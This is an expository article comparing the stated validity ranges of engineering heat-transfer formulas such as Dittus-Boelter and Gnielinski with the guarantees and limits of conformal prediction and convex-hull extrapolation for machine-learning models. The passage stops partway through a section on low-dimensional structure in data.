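# Stated domains of validity for machine-learning models

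## What engineering formulas state about their own limits

A domain of validity is the set of conditions under which the outputs of a formula or model hold to a stated accuracy. Engineers have published formulas with such conditions for about a century. A handbook gives the equation, the range of conditions it is based on and, in good cases, the error to expect within that range. Machine-learning models, which computers build from examples, now do some of the work that formulas used to do and much that no formula did. They usually come with an average accuracy and a paragraph on intended uses. Statisticians, chemists, materials scientists and computer scientists have studied, mostly separately, whether learned models could come with conditions like those for engineering formulas. Engineering practice is the natural standard for judging their answers, although it is less orderly than its reputation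 suggests.

### One formula and its error

The Dittus-Boelter equation predicts how readily heat passes between the wall of a pipe and a fluid in turbulent flow inside it:

Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8 Pr^0.4

All three symbols stand for numbers without units. Nu, the Nusselt number, is the ratio of the heat that passes between wall and fluid to the heat that would pass by conduction alone if the fluid stood still. Re, the Reynolds number, is the fluid's speed times the pipe's diameter, divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity (its viscosity over its density). It is higher for faster flows and thinner fluids. Pr, the Prandtl number, is the rate at which momentum spreads through the fluid divided by the rate at which heat does, and it depends only on the fluid. It is about 0.7 for air, about 7 for water at room temperature, and several hundred for some motor oils. The exponent on Pr is 0.4 when the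 wall heats the fluid and 0.3 when the wall cools it.

The open-source Python library ht gives the usual conditions as Re of at least 10,000, Pr between 0.6 and 160, and a pipe at least 10 diameters long. Water at room temperature, moving at 2 metres per second through a long 5 cm pipe, is well within these limits, with an Re of 100,000 and a Pr of 7. Since 100,000^0.8 is 10,000 and 7^0.4 is about 2.18, Nu is 0.023 × 10,000 × 2.18, or roughly 501. Each square metre of wall therefore transfers about 6,000 watts for every degree of temperature difference between wall and water.

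How good is the 501? Nuclear Power's *Gnielinski Equation*, a reference page for engineers, warns of errors as large as 25%. The equation in that page's title is a later and more elaborate formula for the same job:

Nu = (f/8)(Re − 1000) Pr / [1 + 12.7 (f/8)^0.5 (Pr^(2/3) − 1)]

Here f is the friction factor, a measure of the pressure lost to friction in the pipe, which for smooth pipes is (0.79 ln Re − 1.64)^−2. For the same water in the same pipe, the formula gives 599, so the Dittus-Boelter result is 16% lower. *Heat transfer coefficients of laminar, transitional, quasi-turbulent and turbulent flow in circular tubes* (Meyer, Everts and colleagues, 2019) compared the standard formulas with 1,180 new measurements. Dittus-Boelter was off by 14% on average, and 76% of the measurements fell within 20% of its predictions. Against older published measurements, its average error was 17%. These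 averages partly reflect use of the formula outside its usual range, because two-thirds of the 1,180 measurements come from test series that never went above Re 11,300, which is just above where that range begins.

### Where a range comes from

Some formulas are limited by the range of the measurements behind them. Turbulent flow obeys known equations that nobody can solve in their general form, so engineers use formulas fitted to measurements. The online encyclopedia Thermopedia points out that these formulas necessarily cover limited ranges of flow.

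Meyer and colleagues reviewed the experiments behind six well-known pipe formulas. Most of that work dates from 1922 to 1936, when experimenters pumped water, kerosene, benzene, butyl alcohol and various oils through tubes narrower than 2 cm. The highest Reynolds number in the records they could obtain is 401,600. The highest Prandtl number they know of in turbulent flow is 276, for a light motor oil; thicker oils are so hard to pump that many of the tests on them never became turbulent. Yet the printed ranges of the six formulas extend as far as Re = 5 million and Pr = 100,000. The review concludes that the outer parts of these ranges are extrapolation, the use of a formula beyond the conditions of its tests. It lists Dittus-Boelter as valid up to Re = 1 million, although the source data the team could find for that formula end near 51,000.

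Other limits mark a change in the physics. Below an Re of about 2,300, the flow is normally laminar, which means the fluid moves in parallel layers without the sideways mixing that carries heat in turbulent flow. Far enough down a pipe whose wall has a uniform temperature, Nu then settles at 3.66, regardless of Re and Pr. If the water in the 5 cm pipe slows to 4 centimetres per second, Re drops to 2,000, and Dittus-Boelter gives an Nu of 22, about six times the laminar value.

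The physics also changes below the lower limit on Pr. The heat-transfer textbook from MIT (2024) explains that in liquid metals, with a Pr of 0.01 or less, heat spreads by conduction far beyond the slow layer of fluid at the wall, so viscosity has almost no effect and Nu depends mainly on the product of Re and Pr. At Re = 100,000 and Pr = 0.01, a formula fitted to liquid-metal measurements gives a Nu of about 10, while Dittus-Boelter gives 36. In both cases, the formula still produces a number outside its range, and nothing in the result shows that the inputs were out of range.

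The condition on pipe length is of a third kind, because it doesn't mark a sharp change. Heat transfer is better near the inlet, where the flow is still settling, and Gnielinski's correction for this multiplies Nu by 1 + (D/L)^(2/3), where D is the diameter and L the length. That adds 22% at 10 diameters and 7% at 60. The ht library requires 10 diameters, and *Internal Flow*, a BYU course sheet, requires more than 60. Both limits are defensible, but they allow different errors. In neither source is the error stated beside the limit, and a limit is hard to interpret without it.

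### Disagreement over the same equation

The stated range of validity for Gnielinski's equation varies between publications. Jaćimović and Genić (2026), in *A New Approach to Correlate Heat Transfer Data for Turbulent Flow in Smooth Pipes*, point out that Gnielinski gave one lower limit in 1976 and a stricter one in 2013. Other works give still different ranges, including the table *Selected conventional heat transfer correlations from the literature* in *Nanoscale Research Letters*.

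| Where the range appears | Re from | Re to | Pr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnielinski 1976, according to Jaćimović and Genić | 2,300 | 1 million | 0.5 to 500 |
| Gnielinski 2013, according to Jaćimović and Genić | 4,000 | 1 million | no figure |
| Meyer and colleagues | 2,300 | 1 million | 0.6 to 100,000 |
| ht | 2,300 | 5 million | 0.5 to 2,000 |
| BYU | 3,000 | 5 million | 0.5 to 2,000 |
| *Selected conventional heat transfer correlations* | 3,000 | 50,000 | no figure |

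The upper limits differ by a factor of 100. The 50,000 may be a misprint for 5 million, but a reader with only that table would have to put the 5 cm water pipe outside the range. The difference in the lower limits is easier to justify, because flow between Re 2,000 and 4,000 is neither fully laminar nor fully turbulent, and specialists disagree about which formula to trust there.

The formulas' names and constants also differ between sources. Williams, in *If the Dittus and Boelter equation is really the McAdams equation*, attributes the modern form of Dittus-Boelter to another engineer, McAdams, and the ht documentation gives the original different leading coefficients, 0.0243 for heating and 0.0265 for cooling. The BYU sheet prints an exponent in the liquid-metal formula as 0.287 where the MIT textbook has 0.827, an error that would halve the answer in the example above.

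Software does not necessarily enforce a formula's stated limits. The ht library has an option meant to return only the formulas that suit the user's conditions, but its code includes Dittus-Boelter whenever it classifies the flow as turbulent. It does not check the minimum Reynolds number of 10,000 or the Prandtl number limits given in the library's own documentation.

### Why the range fits on one line

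Heat transfer in a long pipe depends on six quantities: the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density, viscosity, heat capacity and thermal conductivity. Testing five values of each in every combination would take 15,625 tests. Dimensional analysis greatly reduces that number. A physical law cannot depend on whether people measure in metres or feet, so the quantities can enter it only in combinations whose units cancel. The six quantities and the heat transfer coefficient make seven, and their units are built from four basic ones, for mass, length, time and temperature. Seven minus four leaves three independent combinations, which can be chosen as the Nusselt, Reynolds and Prandtl numbers (Nu, Re and Pr). Testing five values each of Re and Pr takes 25 tests, and the range of the resulting formula can be stated as an interval for Re, an interval for Pr and a condition on the pipe's length.

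The same argument justifies using a formula for pipe sizes that weren't tested. The 5 cm pipe is wider than any tube in the data of Meyer and colleagues or of Jaćimović and Genić, where the widest is about 19 mm. If width affects the result only through Re, this difference doesn't matter, because an Re of 100,000 is well within the range of both sets of tests.

The list of quantities has to be complete, and the tests must have varied each of them. In one example from the MIT textbook, the tests apparently had not varied gravity. Rohsenow's well-known formula for boiling has heat transfer rising with the square root of gravity, but data suggest a much weaker dependence, perhaps the eighth root. The two agree on Earth. On the Moon, with a sixth of Earth's gravity, the formula predicts 41% of the heat transfer on Earth, while the weaker law predicts 80%. The textbook warns against using the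 formula in anything but Earth-normal gravity. A condition that stayed constant in every test is also a limit, and it's the kind people most easily leave off the list.

### Safety factors and partial factors

A safety factor is a margin by which a design exceeds the calculated requirement, to cover error and variation. Suppose a steel rod must support 20 kilonewtons of fixed equipment and up to 10 kilonewtons of stored goods, and the steel yields at 250 newtons per square millimetre. Without a safety factor, the rod needs a cross-section of 30,000 / 250 = 120 square millimetres. With a safety factor of 2, the designer specifies 240 square millimetres.

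Partial factors split that single margin among the things that are uncertain. European structural codes commonly multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable loads by 1.5, because stored goods are harder to predict than bolted-down equipment. The design load becomes 1.35 × 20 + 1.5 × 10 = 42 kilonewtons. If the designer also divides the strength by 1.1 to allow for weak steel, the rod needs 42,000 / 227, about 185 square millimetres. That is an overall margin of 1.54, and it would grow if more of the load were goods and shrink if more were equipment. (The strength figure often has caution built in already, as a statistical allowable, a value that nearly all specimens exceed.)

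Both kinds of factor cover moderate errors in quantities that the designer has considered, such as a heavier load, a weaker batch of steel, or a somewhat inaccurate formula. If the true heat transfer in the water pipe might be 25% below the calculated figure, a third more wall area makes up for it, since 1/0.75 is 1.33. That extra area is far too little if the flow turns laminar and the formula is wrong by a factor of six. Similarly, a factor on load and strength doesn't protect the rod against corrosion or against cold that makes the steel brittle. Margins are sized for errors inside the domain of validity, so someone still has to check that the case falls within it. During Columbia's last flight in 2003, for example, engineers used Crater, an equation for debris damage to the space shuttle's tiles, on a piece of foam far larger than any in the equation's test data.

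### The five parts of a complete statement

Put together, a full engineering statement about a formula has five parts:

1. Variables that a user can measure, with limits on each. Re and Pr qualify, because a flow meter, a thermometer, a ruler and a table of fluid properties are enough to work them out.
2. The error claimed inside those limits, as an average, a worst case or a share of cases within some band.
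3. The tests behind the claim: how many, on what materials, over what span.
4. The margin to add in design.
5. What to do outside the limits, whether that means another formula, a new test or leaving the design alone.

Few published formulas come with all five, and the Dittus-Boelter formula often appears with only the first. Jaćimović and Genić come closer than most, though they leave the margin to the designer. Their new formulas rest on 1,025 experiments with liquids and gases, and they report that the data cover Re from 2,011 to 522,000, Pr from 0.18 to 414, and pipes 38 to 213 diameters long. Above Re = 4,000, the typical error (root mean square) is 15.3%, and the largest errors are 49% in one direction and 50% in the other. They give a different formula for Re between 2,000 and 4,000, with a typical error of 23.4%, and a third for laminar flow below 2,000.

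The pair measured the new formulas' errors on the same experiments they had used to fit them. Gnielinski's equation, which had an error of 21.8% on the turbulent part of the data, was not fitted to those experiments. Some of the gap between 15.3% and 21.8% may therefore come from fitting the new formulas to these particular experiments, and only new measurements could show how much.

### What a learned model is, and what it lacks

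People who build learned models worry about the same problem, and most of their basic vocabulary comes from dealing with it. A learned model is also a formula fitted to data, but a far larger one. Dittus-Boelter has three adjustable numbers (0.023, 0.8 and 0.4), while a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays may have tens of millions, called parameters. A computer sets them by processing many thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, the training data, and gradually adjusting the parameters until the model's outputs match the diagnoses. With that many parameters, a model can nearly memorise its examples, so a good score on the training data is weak evidence that it will do well on new X-rays. Developers therefore keep some of the labelled cases out of training as a test set. The test error is how often, or by how much, the model is wrong on those cases.

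Test error is a valid measurement of a model's average error over one population of cases. If the test X-rays came from the same hospitals as the training X-rays, it estimates how well the model will do on further X-rays from those hospitals. Another hospital may have different scanners, older patients or less pneumonia. Such a difference between the population a model was built on and the one it is used on is called distribution shift, and test error is no guarantee of how well the model will perform under it.

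Pipe formulas also lose accuracy under distribution shift. Meyer and colleagues fitted a new equation to their 1,180 points, nearly all of them for water, with Pr between 3 and 10. Its average error was 4.4% on those points and 15% on about 1,150 measurements from other laboratories, with Pr from 0.47 to 276. Part of the increase must come from errors in the older measurements, whose accuracy nobody recorded. The equation did better than its 15% average on some fluids far from those it was fitted to, with errors of 11% on gases and 9% on two sets of measurements with thick oils. This is likely because physics and earlier experiments had already fixed much of the equation's form. In particular, the team used an exponent for Pr, 0.42, that earlier researchers had established for Pr from 0.46 to 346, instead of fitting one to their own narrow range.

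Most of the five parts of a formula's stated limits are hard to supply for a model trained on X-rays. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 50,176 brightness values. A developer can print the lowest and highest value of each pixel in the training data, but a photograph of a cat would probably fall within those ranges. No known dimensional analysis reduces the pixels to two or three numbers that determine how the model will behave, and no theory marks where one regime ends and another begins, as fluid mechanics does for flow. The reported error is an average over the test set and isn't tied to limits on measurable variables. The developer can describe the tests, but a safety margin is harder to provide. A thicker rod is safer against any excess load, whereas a model that raises the alarm more readily misses fewer cases of pneumonia but sends more healthy people for treatment. Outside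 its limits, the model will still return a diagnosis, even for the cat. Dittus-Boelter also returns a number for laminar flow, but an engineer can calculate Re in a minute and see that 2,000 is below the required 10,000.

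## Conformal prediction: a guaranteed error rate and its condition

An average test error is of limited use for judging how far off a single prediction might be. Conformal prediction turns any model's output into an interval, or a set of possible answers, that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. This rate is mathematically guaranteed, even for bad models and small amounts of data. The only condition is exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information, so a new case is statistically like the earlier ones.

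*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. Most users run split conformal prediction, a version that takes less computation, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. Developers have since applied it to models of chemicals and to language models.

### The algorithm

Suppose a hospital has records of patients who took a certain drug, and wants a model that predicts from age, family history and symptoms how far the drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Split conformal prediction takes four steps:

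1. Train the model f on some of the records and keep the other n as a calibration set, labelled cases that play no part in training.
2. Give each calibration patient a score, the size of the model's error: S = |y − f(x)|, where x is what the hospital knew beforehand and y is the actual drop in blood pressure.
3. Choose α, the share of misses to allow. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
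4. For a new patient, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg for a new patient, the interval runs from 6 to 18 mmHg. When k is larger than n, only an infinite interval keeps the guarantee. At α = 0.1, this happens with fewer than nine calibration patients.

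The score can be any measure of how badly a case fits the model. For example, dividing each error by an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty makes the intervals wider for patients who are hard to predict. For a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, a common score is minus the probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis. The output is then the set of diagnoses whose probability reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 30%, an X-ray that the model rates 60% healthy and 40% pneumonia gets both labels.

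### Why the rate holds

Formally, n + 1 cases are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, and so do names drawn from a hat without replacement.

The new patient's score is not yet known, but if the new patient and the 99 calibration patients are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The interval contains the new patient's true value exactly when the new score is no larger than q, meaning it is among the k smallest of the n + 1 scores. The probability of that is k/(n + 1), here 90/100. Because k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, this probability is never below 1 − α. Ties can only raise it, and without ties it exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

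The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model has large errors, so q is large and the intervals are wide, but they still contain the truth 90% of the time. The guarantee does require the developer to treat the calibration patients and the new patient alike. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so scores from the training data would be too small. In a less obvious case, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, a developer picks whichever of two models has smaller errors on the calibration set. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the choice favours the calibration patients over the new one.

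### The luck of one calibration set

The 90% is an average over which patients end up in the calibration set and which patient comes next. But a hospital has one calibration set, which it may use for years, so the share of its future patients whose intervals contain the true value could be somewhat above or below 90%.

If the patients are independent draws from one population and no scores tie, that share follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, which is Beta(90, 10) in the example. This is because each calibration score can be replaced by the share of the population with a smaller score. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the model is, and the coverage is the 90th smallest of the 99. Its mean is 0.90 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1/101, so the standard deviation is about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 90%, and about 6% give one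 below 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives low coverage. More calibration data shrinks that tail, and with 999 patients the standard deviation drops to 0.01.

The coverage observed in a batch of new patients also varies with which patients are in the batch. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) gives the exact distribution of this coverage for a batch of any size. With 99 calibration patients and 100 new ones, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so finding that 84 of the 100 intervals contain the true value would not be strong evidence of a problem.

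### Engineering allowables

Engineers have used nearly the same mathematics as conformal prediction for decades. They often design with strength figures called statistical allowables. The two standard kinds are the B-basis value, which at least 90% of the material exceeds, and the A-basis value, which at least 99% exceeds, both with 95% confidence. In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks showed how to calculate such limits without assuming a particular distribution of strengths.

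The simplest version tests n specimens and takes the strength of the weakest as the allowable. For a B-basis value, this goes wrong only if all n specimens come from the strongest 90% of the material, because then the weakest of them is stronger than the value that 90% of the material exceeds. The probability of that is 0.9^n, which first falls below 5% at 29 specimens (4.7%, compared with 5.2% for 28). For an A-basis value, the probability is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at 299 specimens.

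A 90% conformal bound would need only nine specimens, since a tenth has a nine-in-ten chance of not being the weakest. But in 0.9^9, or 39%, of samples, the weakest of nine is above the true 10th percentile of strength, which is too high for a B-basis value. The engineer wants 95% confidence in this particular allowable, whereas standard conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over many calibration sets. The hospital can get the engineer's kind of guarantee by taking a higher score from its sorted list. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives the identity that links the Beta distribution to coin-toss probabilities. With 99 patients, this leads to using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which lowers the chance that true coverage is below 90% to 2.5%. The higher score provides a margin in the engineering sense, but it also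 widens the hospital's intervals.

The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) points out that doing without assumptions requires more test specimens. If strengths follow a normal distribution, an engineer can calculate a B-basis value from ten specimens by subtracting about 2.36 standard deviations from the mean of the test results. That calculation is only as good as the assumption of normality, and it depends most on the far tail of the distribution, where ten specimens give almost no evidence.

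### Coverage on average and coverage for one patient

The guarantee applies to marginal coverage, the share of all cases whose true value falls inside the interval. Conditional coverage is the same share for one particular kind of input, and it can be very different. If the intervals contain the true value for 95% of patients in nine-tenths of the population and for 45% in the remaining tenth, marginal coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. This meets a 90% guarantee exactly, even though the intervals miss the true value for 55% of patients in the smaller group.

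Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a more extreme example in which a doctor's statements could be right 95% of the time overall but never right for patients under 25. They argue that patients want information that is accurate for their own circumstances rather than for other patients. The basic algorithm also normally produces uneven coverage, because it gives every patient an interval of the same width. If some patients respond to the drug more erratically than others, their intervals are too narrow and everyone else's are too wide.

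An engineering formula's stated range is closer to a conditional claim. An engineer who reads that Dittus-Boelter is accurate to within 25% for Re above 10,000 expects that accuracy at both 10,000 and 100,000, and would feel misled if the formula were accurate at only one of them.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every input

Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can usefully guarantee conditional coverage at every input without further assumptions. When the inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees it for every possible population must produce intervals that are infinitely long on average.

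The proof works for any input x and any output y, such as a 60-year-old with a particular history whose blood pressure drops by 500. Consider a second population, identical to the real one except that one patient in a million is exactly this case. Every patient with input x in the second population has the outcome 500, so a method that guarantees 90% coverage there must include 500 in its interval for x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 patients from the second population has a 99.9% chance of containing no such patient, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample of the real one. The method must therefore include 500 for the real population at least 89.9% of the time. Making the odd case rarer raises this to 90%, and because y was arbitrary, the same holds for every number. A method can do just as well by ignoring the data and reporting an interval that contains every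 number nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise.

The result is strong because it applies even to well-behaved populations. No method can give short intervals when outcomes vary smoothly with the inputs and long ones only when they don't, because a finite sample can't rule out a narrow spike between the observed points. Engineers use physics to rule out such spikes. They trust a pipe formula between two tested Reynolds numbers because they know of nothing in the flow that could make heat transfer jump there.

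Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, one that holds for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get 95% coverage in every such subgroup is to use intervals with 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of patients, fall in the same tenth, coverage there is still 95%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. They also need at least 199 calibration cases to be finite. The team proved that no method does essentially better, because the guarantee must hold for every large enough subgroup. When each patient's inputs are unique, it is always possible to define such a subgroup, by inputs alone, that consists largely of people with unusual outcomes.

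### Guarantees for chosen groups

Guarantees become possible again when the developer names the groups in advance. The simplest approach, called Mondrian conformal prediction, divides the population into groups that don't overlap and runs the algorithm separately in each. It would fix the 95/45 example by giving the poorly covered tenth its own, larger q. This requires more data, since each group's coverage now depends on the size of its own calibration set. Two sexes, ten age bands and five hospitals make 100 groups, which would need 9,900 calibration patients at 99 per group.

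The groups can also be defined by the correct answer. If only 5% of X-rays show pneumonia, a system that reports "healthy" for everyone has 95% marginal coverage but misses every sick patient, so marginal coverage alone is not enough to judge a model that looks for something rare. Calibrating separately on X-rays with and without pneumonia guarantees 90% coverage in each group.

Real groups overlap, because a patient can be over 60, diabetic and at a particular hospital. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles this by replacing the single threshold q with one that depends on the groups a patient belongs to. Coverage in each group is then at least 1 − α, and exceeds it by at most k / ((n + 1)p), where k is the number of groups, n is the number of calibration cases and p is the group's share of the population. With 20 groups and 19,999 calibration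 cases, the excess is at most one percentage point for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. With 1,999 cases the bound is ten points, which at α = 0.1 allows any coverage from 90% to 100%.

They started from the fact that coverage for every single input is the same thing as coverage under every possible change in the mix of inputs. A developer can instead choose a family of changes to protect against, such as those that make one or more named groups more common. For very rich families, exact coverage is again impossible, but the method can estimate the coverage it does achieve under a given change. In simulations, these estimates closely matched the observed coverage. A figure like "84% for patients of this kind" may be more useful than a guarantee, and it is closer to how handbooks give errors.

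More data allows a richer family of groups. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. If each group consists of all inputs within some distance of a given one, the dimension is the number of input variables plus one. For Re and Pr it is three, and a few thousand measurements would help considerably. For an X-ray of 50,176 pixels it is 50,177. One of their theorems implies that with fewer than about 25,000 labelled images, no method can guarantee coverage for all groups of similar X-rays in any exchangeable data without using the crude solution of much wider intervals.

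*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) avoids the impossibility results in another way. It aims to control an average over inputs that gives concentrated misses more weight than scattered ones. With k = 2, for example, this would be the root mean square of the miss rate, which is 10% if every patient has a 10% chance of a miss and 18% in the 95/45 example.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

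Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. The best-understood kind is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. For example, a new clinic may have older patients, but a drug works the same way for a patient of a given age and history.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) shows how to restore the guarantee. Each calibration score gets a weight equal to how common that kind of input is in the new population divided by how common it was in the old one. Suppose 80% of the old population and 80 of the 100 calibration patients are under 60, but only 20% of the new clinic's patients are. Each younger calibration patient gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each of the 20 older ones gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The new patient's weight is also included in the total, with an infinitely large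 score because the real one is unknown. The threshold q is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. If the new patient is 60 or older, the total is 20 + 80 + 4 = 104, and the 20 older calibration patients account for 77% of it.

With these weights, a few cases have most of the influence. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes the result as a smaller effective sample and less reliable coverage. The usual rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives about 31 for the 100 patients.

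Weighting also has a limit that resembles an engineering range. If a kind of patient made up one in a thousand of the old population and one in ten of the new one, such a patient has a weight of 100, about half the total in this example. The remaining weight can't reach 90%, so the interval is infinite. If the old population had no such patients, the weight is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply. The algorithm can identify these out-of-range inputs only if the hospital knows the ratio of the two populations. In practice, the hospital would have to estimate that ratio from a sample of patients at the new clinic, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee.

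The standard method also assumes that the shift does not depend on the calibration data. This is false when people use a model to decide which case to look at next, as when a chemist picks the most promising molecules to test. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends weighting to such cases. The guarantee does exist for any distribution, but using it requires knowing how likely each ordering of the data was. Exchangeability is the special case in which all orderings are equally likely, so these probabilities don't have to be worked out.

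Often nobody can describe the shift at all. For that situation, Barber and co-authors derived a bound on the damage in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022):

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i as a share of the total, which the developer fixes in advance. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if case i and the new case traded places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose half the calibration X-rays come from an old scanner, with a distance of 0.4, and half from the current one, with a distance of 0. With equal weights, the loss is at most 20 percentage points, so a nominal 90% is at least 70%. Cutting the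 weight of the old X-rays to a tenth reduces their share to 9% and the possible loss to about 4 points. Because the bound depends on scores rather than images, the loss can be small even when two scanners produce very different images, as long as the model makes similar errors on both.

The weak point is the 0.4, which I have simply supposed.

A hospital would have to estimate it, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls impractical unless the hospital knows the probability densities of both populations. The paper proposes other bounds on the loss, which a developer can estimate from unlabelled cases in the new population. It also restates the basic limit that no method can guarantee coverage for an arbitrary new population.

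Theory from 2026 has tightened the bounds. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which is often much smaller. If one clinic records errors exactly and another rounds them to the nearest tenth, the total variation distance between the two sets of scores is 1, but the curves almost coincide. In one of the paper's examples, the older bound allows a loss of more than 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing, while the new one still supports an interval with 90% coverage in large samples. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* measures departures from independent sampling against the Beta distribution, and so addresses the unlucky calibration sets as well as the average. Using either result still requires some knowledge of how far the new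 scores differ from the old ones.

### What a user can check

Exchangeability is a condition on how the new case and the earlier ones were drawn from the population, so unlike a limit on Re, it can't be checked by measuring a single X-ray. A strange-looking scan may be exchangeable with the calibration set, which also contains strange scans, while an ordinary-looking one may come from a hospital where the model does badly. Given the photograph of a cat, the conformal version still returns a set of diagnoses, but its 90% guarantee no longer applies.

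Users who learn the true outcomes can check the condition over many cases by counting how often the intervals contain the truth and comparing that rate with the promised one, allowing for chance variation. With 99 calibration patients and 100 new ones, a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% would be only a little over two standard deviations, so users could easily miss it. With 999 calibration patients and 1,000 new ones, the same fall would be more than seven standard deviations, but by then doctors would have used a thousand intervals, about 200 of them wrong.

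A B-basis allowable has the same weakness, since nobody can tell from one steel bar whether it comes from the same population as the 29 specimens. The allowable works because people work to keep the population the same, by fixing the alloy and heat treatment in a specification and testing each batch at the mill. A hospital could do something similar for a learned model by recording which clinics, scanners and referral rules the calibration cases came from, and recalibrating whenever one of them changes.

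## Ranges over many inputs: what can be proved and what cannot

An engineer can check a single case against a handbook range but not against a conformal guarantee. The simplest way to give a learned model such a range is to list the minimum and maximum of every input in its training data. This works when the model has few inputs but not when it has many.

### A table of ranges

Suppose a model has n training cases and a new case comes from the same population. As with conformal scores, the new value of a continuous input is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. It lies outside the observed range only if it is the lowest or the highest, so it lies inside with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With 1,000 training cases, that is 999/1,001, or 99.8%. If the inputs are independent, the probabilities multiply:

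| Number of inputs | Chance that a new case lies within every range |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 14% |

With 1,000 inputs, 86% of ordinary cases would fall outside the table's ranges. More data solves this, since about 200 training cases per input are enough to keep 99% of new cases inside.

A worse problem is that the table's ranges include combinations of inputs that nobody has tested. If each input's range is divided into a lower and an upper half, three inputs give eight combinations, and 1,000 cases provide an average of 125 per combination. Twenty inputs give over a million combinations, of which 1,000 cases can cover at most 0.1%. Correlated inputs leave even more combinations untested. If the patients in a study weigh 45 to 120 kg and are 150 to 200 cm tall, someone who is 200 cm tall and weighs 45 kg falls within the table's ranges. The pipe formulas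 avoid this problem because dimensional analysis reduces their inputs to Re and Pr.

### The convex hull

The convex hull of the training data is a tighter boundary. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A new case lies inside the hull if it equals a weighted average of the training cases, with no negative weights. The hull cuts off empty corners of the table, probably including the very tall, very light patient. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) credits Courrieu with first using the hull as a validity domain for neural networks, in 1994. Many researchers define extrapolation as prediction outside the hull.

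Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that, by that definition, models with more than about 100 inputs almost always extrapolate. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. If there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull goes to zero as d grows. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

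Simple structure in the data doesn't necessarily make new points more likely to fall inside the convex hull of the existing ones. Any point on a circle can be described by its angle alone, yet no point on a circle lies inside the convex hull of other points on it. How likely new points are to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data.

The three researchers also tested real photographs, using an image network that turns each one into 512 numbers, called features. They picked some of the features at random and checked how many test photographs fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs. The share was 90% with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

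Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense is a poor indicator of how well a model will perform, since current models do well on test images outside the hull. The hull is therefore not useful as a domain of validity, because it excludes nearly every case the model handles well. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the same difficulty for models of atoms, where the hull excludes most of a high-dimensional space.

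### Looking for a smaller space

Perhaps the hull fails only because pixels and raw features are the wrong coordinates. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) gives the example of mobile phones, whose positions have three coordinates but nearly all lie on the Earth's two-dimensional surface. Natural images may similarly lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels.

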